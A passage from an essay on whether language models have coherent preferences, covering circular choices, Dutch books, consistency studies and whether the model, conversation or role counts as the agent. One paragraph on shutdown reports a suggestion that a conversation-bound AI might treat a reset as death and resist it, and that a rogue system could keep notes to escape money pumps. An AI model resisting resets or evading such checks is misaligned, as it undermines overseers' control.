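The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A model that gives its most likely answer therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, like Bales's board of directors. A model that samples each answer separately chooses in a circle 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³).

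Goldstein thinks the architecture guarantees this result. He claims that a model that always gives its most likely answer will have circular preferences if its probabilities are spread over enough rankings, and that two rankings are enough for a model that samples. Both claims are too strong. A model that samples only from the rankings A-B-C and B-A-C always puts C last, so its choices can't form a circle if it is asked about each pair once. It might still choose A over B and later B over A, and a dealer could charge it for swapping back and forth.

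A wide spread of rankings doesn't guarantee a circle of choices either. In the bell-curve model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to choices, every ranking has some probability, but the outcome with the higher average utility wins more than half the time, so the most likely answers always fit a single ranking. Goldstein grants that much depends on whether the rankings a model considers largely agree. How often real models choose in circles is therefore an empirical question, and Mazeika and colleagues found such circles rare in the largest models they tested.

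### What training and reasoning change

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Goldstein, but his argument is easier to assess for models whose training went beyond text prediction. He mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the answers people prefer, but calls it irrelevant because the model still uses token probabilities to pick its outputs.

That is true, but his reasons for expecting the probabilities to be spread out come from text prediction. People write different estimates of how likely an event is, so a good predictor of text gives each estimate some probability. Developers also penalise extreme predictions during training. However, if a developer rewards accurate forecasts and "21%" earns the most reward, training will push the model towards that answer whatever people have written.

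The model doesn't have to become certain. If it gave the leading forecast in the table a probability of 0.9, its most likely answers would be 30%, 40% and 70%, and the first two add up to the third. Sampling would still cause occasional errors. If a model follows one ranking in 99% of its answers to each pair, and its errors are independent, its choices will form a cycle about 1% of the time. That falls short of ideal rationality, as Goldstein says, but only slightly.

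He answers that when people fall short of expected utility, we can describe them as mostly maximising it, with some noise or a few biases, whereas a language model's failures are better explained by the model following its token probabilities. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that this explanation excludes others, since by similar reasoning one could say that the model doesn't predict words either and only crunches numbers. A description of how the model produced a choice can be correct while "it nearly always picks the option it ranks higher" is also correct, and more useful to someone trading with the model.

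Training by reward also weakens the case for semantic coherence. Hofweber and colleagues point out that token probabilities concern which token comes next, not whether a claim is true. A model rewarded for correct yes-or-no answers may nearly always answer "yes" to a claim it finds only fairly likely. Goldstein considers a model that deliberately gives up semantic coherence. After denying A and denying B, it assigns a probability of 1 to "no" when asked about "A or B", so its answers are consistent. He replies that this would make the model worse at predicting text, because people who accept A usually accept "A or B". He leaves open whether the method could work for a whole language.

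Further training may still leave a model incoherent. A model can be open to a Dutch book because it lacks semantic coherence, which is nearly the reverse of Goldstein's route. According to *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024), ChatGPT could be exploited because it failed to recognise that differently worded sentences meant the same thing. Qian and He, in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, argue that a model reasoning about what to do can fail to maximise the values it was trained to have.

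Reasoning before answering raises a different problem for Goldstein, who says that choosing the likeliest continuation of a text and choosing the action with the highest expected value are different tasks, and that doing one can't amount to doing the other coherently. But a model can write out the expected-value calculation. Once it has written "0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 =", the likeliest continuation is 21, which is also the right average. The model samples its reasoning randomly too, though, so in another conversation it might start from different forecasts and reach a different average. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities vary with the written reasoning.

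### How much sampling matters

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked models many times for the probability of the same event. The answers varied most when their average was in the middle of the scale and least when it was near 0 or 1. People's answers show the same pattern. If this variation were the main cause of incoherence, averaging a model's answers would remove most of the incoherence.

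In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed models the last 60 daily returns of a share and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in certain ranges. They combined four basic ranges into 14 events and asked about each in a separate conversation. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied most closely, gave identical answers on all five attempts 95% of the time. Its probabilities for these questions therefore varied much less than those in Goldstein's tables.

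Its answers were still incoherent. In one unusually bad case, it gave a 40% chance to a small fall, a 38.33% chance to a small rise, and an 81.67% chance to a small change in either direction, even though the first two add up to 78.33%. For 48 of the 100 combinations of share and date, a bettor could guarantee a profit of at least 0.1 cents per dollar staked. The average guaranteed profit was about 0.2 cents, the lowest of the 15 models tested. The highest, for Mistral Small 3.2, was about 20 cents.

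GPT-OSS-120B became even less coherent when the person asking added an irrelevant remark about having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. This suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from answering related questions separately, with the wording of each question slightly changing the answer. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events at once, the incoherence fell almost to zero, about what rounding would produce. Pairing an event with its opposite also helped, but pairing events with looser logical connections made the answers less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar ran these comparisons on only one model and one kind of question.

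### The agent of the conversation

Goldstein answers his own argument by limiting it to separate conversations. Within one conversation, each new prompt contains the model's earlier answers. If those answers put A at 30% and B at 40%, and A and B can't both happen, a capable model can assign near certainty to 70% as the right answer for "A or B". He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, whose choices include everything the model outputs, from the agent of the context, which exists only within one conversation. His argument raises a problem for the agent of the model but does not rule out the agent of the context.

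GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 questions together, which fits this distinction. But even if an agent is coherent within a conversation, its preferences may depend on the order of the questions. This could happen with the same four rankings if the model gives its most likely answer each time and then drops any ranking that conflicts with its answers so far.

- If the tester first asks about A and B, it chooses A. The rankings left are A-B-C, with a probability of 0.4, and C-A-B, with 0.2, so it goes on to choose B over C and A over C. A comes first.
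- If the tester first asks about A and C, it chooses C. Three rankings are left, with a probability of 0.2 each. Two of them put B above A, so it chooses B over A, and A comes last.

Neither conversation contains circular preferences, and a tester who saw only one would find nothing wrong. Goldstein compares such an agent to a resolute chooser. He leaves open whether its earlier answers give it new preferences or only override the ones it has.

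The philosopher David Chalmers suggests that people talking to an AI are talking to a "thread", a series of machines that pass on the conversation so far, as long as the persona stays consistent enough. A provider can run each reply on a different machine, which may make a conversation seem too insubstantial to be an agent. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes Chalmers's answer that a shopping cart on a website also runs on many machines but is a real, lasting thing that people can use.

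The choice of agent also matters for shutdown. If the agent is the model and its preferences are stable, it has little reason to mind when a conversation ends, because the next one will have the same goals. An agent that exists only within a conversation can't expect its goals to carry over, and Goldstein suggests that it might see a reset as a form of death and resist it. He thinks shorter conversations could be safer, because they give a system's preferences less time to settle. He also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a rogue AI system, though a system that kept notes between conversations could avoid this.

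### Testing within a role

A third candidate is the role that the model plays. Anthropic compares language models to actors or authors that can simulate a vast range of characters, including the assistant that users talk to. An author can write a miser and a gambler without having inconsistent preferences about money. Andrews therefore advises testers to fix a role for each batch of questions, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, and to test for consistency within that role. He says it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. Answers that change with the wording of the question do count as violations.

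Preferences vary with the role. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that GPT-4 became less averse to losses when it played a teenager, and that its attitudes shifted differently when it advised people of various ages. A tester who pooled these answers would combine the preferences of several characters.

*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) tested whether a model's choices are consistent within a single role. The system prompt made OpenAI's o1-mini a biotechnology expert, an economist or an agent with no expert role. Each agent then took the shopping test for GARP, with 100 points to spend on two goods at changing prices, and made 100 series of 25 purchases.

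| Role | Average efficiency index | GARP violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 99 |
| None, in a later version | 0.850 | 70 |
| Economist | 0.298 | 100 |
| Biotechnology expert | 0.127 | 88 |

Wen concludes that specialisation makes agents less rational. The efficiency index is 1 when purchases don't conflict, so these drops are very large. An agent would score 0.1 if it spent all of a $100 budget on apples when apples cost $10 and oranges $1, and all of it on oranges when the prices were reversed. Perhaps a model playing an expert treats a high price as a sign of quality.

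The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The agent with no role had already violated GARP almost as often as possible, so the roles made the conflicts more severe but hardly more common. Wen also compares his agents with GPT-3.5, using data from *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). He reports an index of 0.873 for GPT-3.5, while Andrews reports averages above 0.997 from the same study. Chen and colleagues found that giving the model an age or a gender made little difference to its consistency, so not every role has the effect Wen describes.

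A role can also be too vague to pick out one agent. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) shows that Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted the role of a clinician differently in separate conversations. If one clinician is cautious and the next is bold, a tester who uses the same role description each time may still be testing different characters. Further training may reduce the problem for the default assistant because, according to *On the functional self of LLMs*, it moves models away from imitating whoever might have written a text and towards a consistent persona.

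### One agent or several

Suppose a shopping assistant prefers a train to a flight in one conversation, a flight to a bus in another, and a bus to a train in a third. Whether these preferences violate transitivity depends on whether the agent is the model, the conversation or the role.

| The agent is | Answers that have to fit together | What the three choices show |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Everything the model outputs | One agent has circular preferences. |
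| The conversation | Answers within one conversation | Three agents disagree. |
| The role | Answers given in the same role, in any conversation | One agent has circular preferences if the role was the same each time. Otherwise, different agents disagree. |

Whether Wen's economist was inconsistent depends on what counts as the agent. Wen says he began each round in a fresh conversation to remove the influence of earlier rounds. If the agent is the role, the economist contradicted itself badly, but if it is the conversation, there were many economists and none could try to be consistent with the others. The same applies to beliefs. When Yamin and colleagues asked in one conversation for the probability that a patient had a disease and in another for a diagnosis, a mismatch was a fault in the model or the role but not in either conversation.

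This freedom creates the same difficulty as Maurice's redescribed holidays. A tester can make any choices satisfy transitivity by dividing outcomes or agents finely enough. If every answer comes from a new agent, no agent makes two choices, so none can violate the axioms. The tester therefore has to decide what counts as one agent before seeing the answers, and for a reason other than the result.

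How a system is used often gives a reason for choosing where to test its coherence. A company that runs a thousand trading conversations from one bank account loses money when they trade in a circle, whether or not philosophers would call them one agent, so it should test across conversations. Someone who plans a holiday with a model in a single long conversation mainly needs that conversation to be consistent, though they would also want the plan to stay the same if they had mentioned an irrelevant detail, such as the coffee they were drinking.

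What counts as the agent also affects how to fix the inconsistency. If the trading conversations are each consistent but disagree with one another, the company could give them a shared record of past trades. If a single conversation makes circular trades with its earlier trades in view, it already has such a record, so the company will have to change the model or its instructions.
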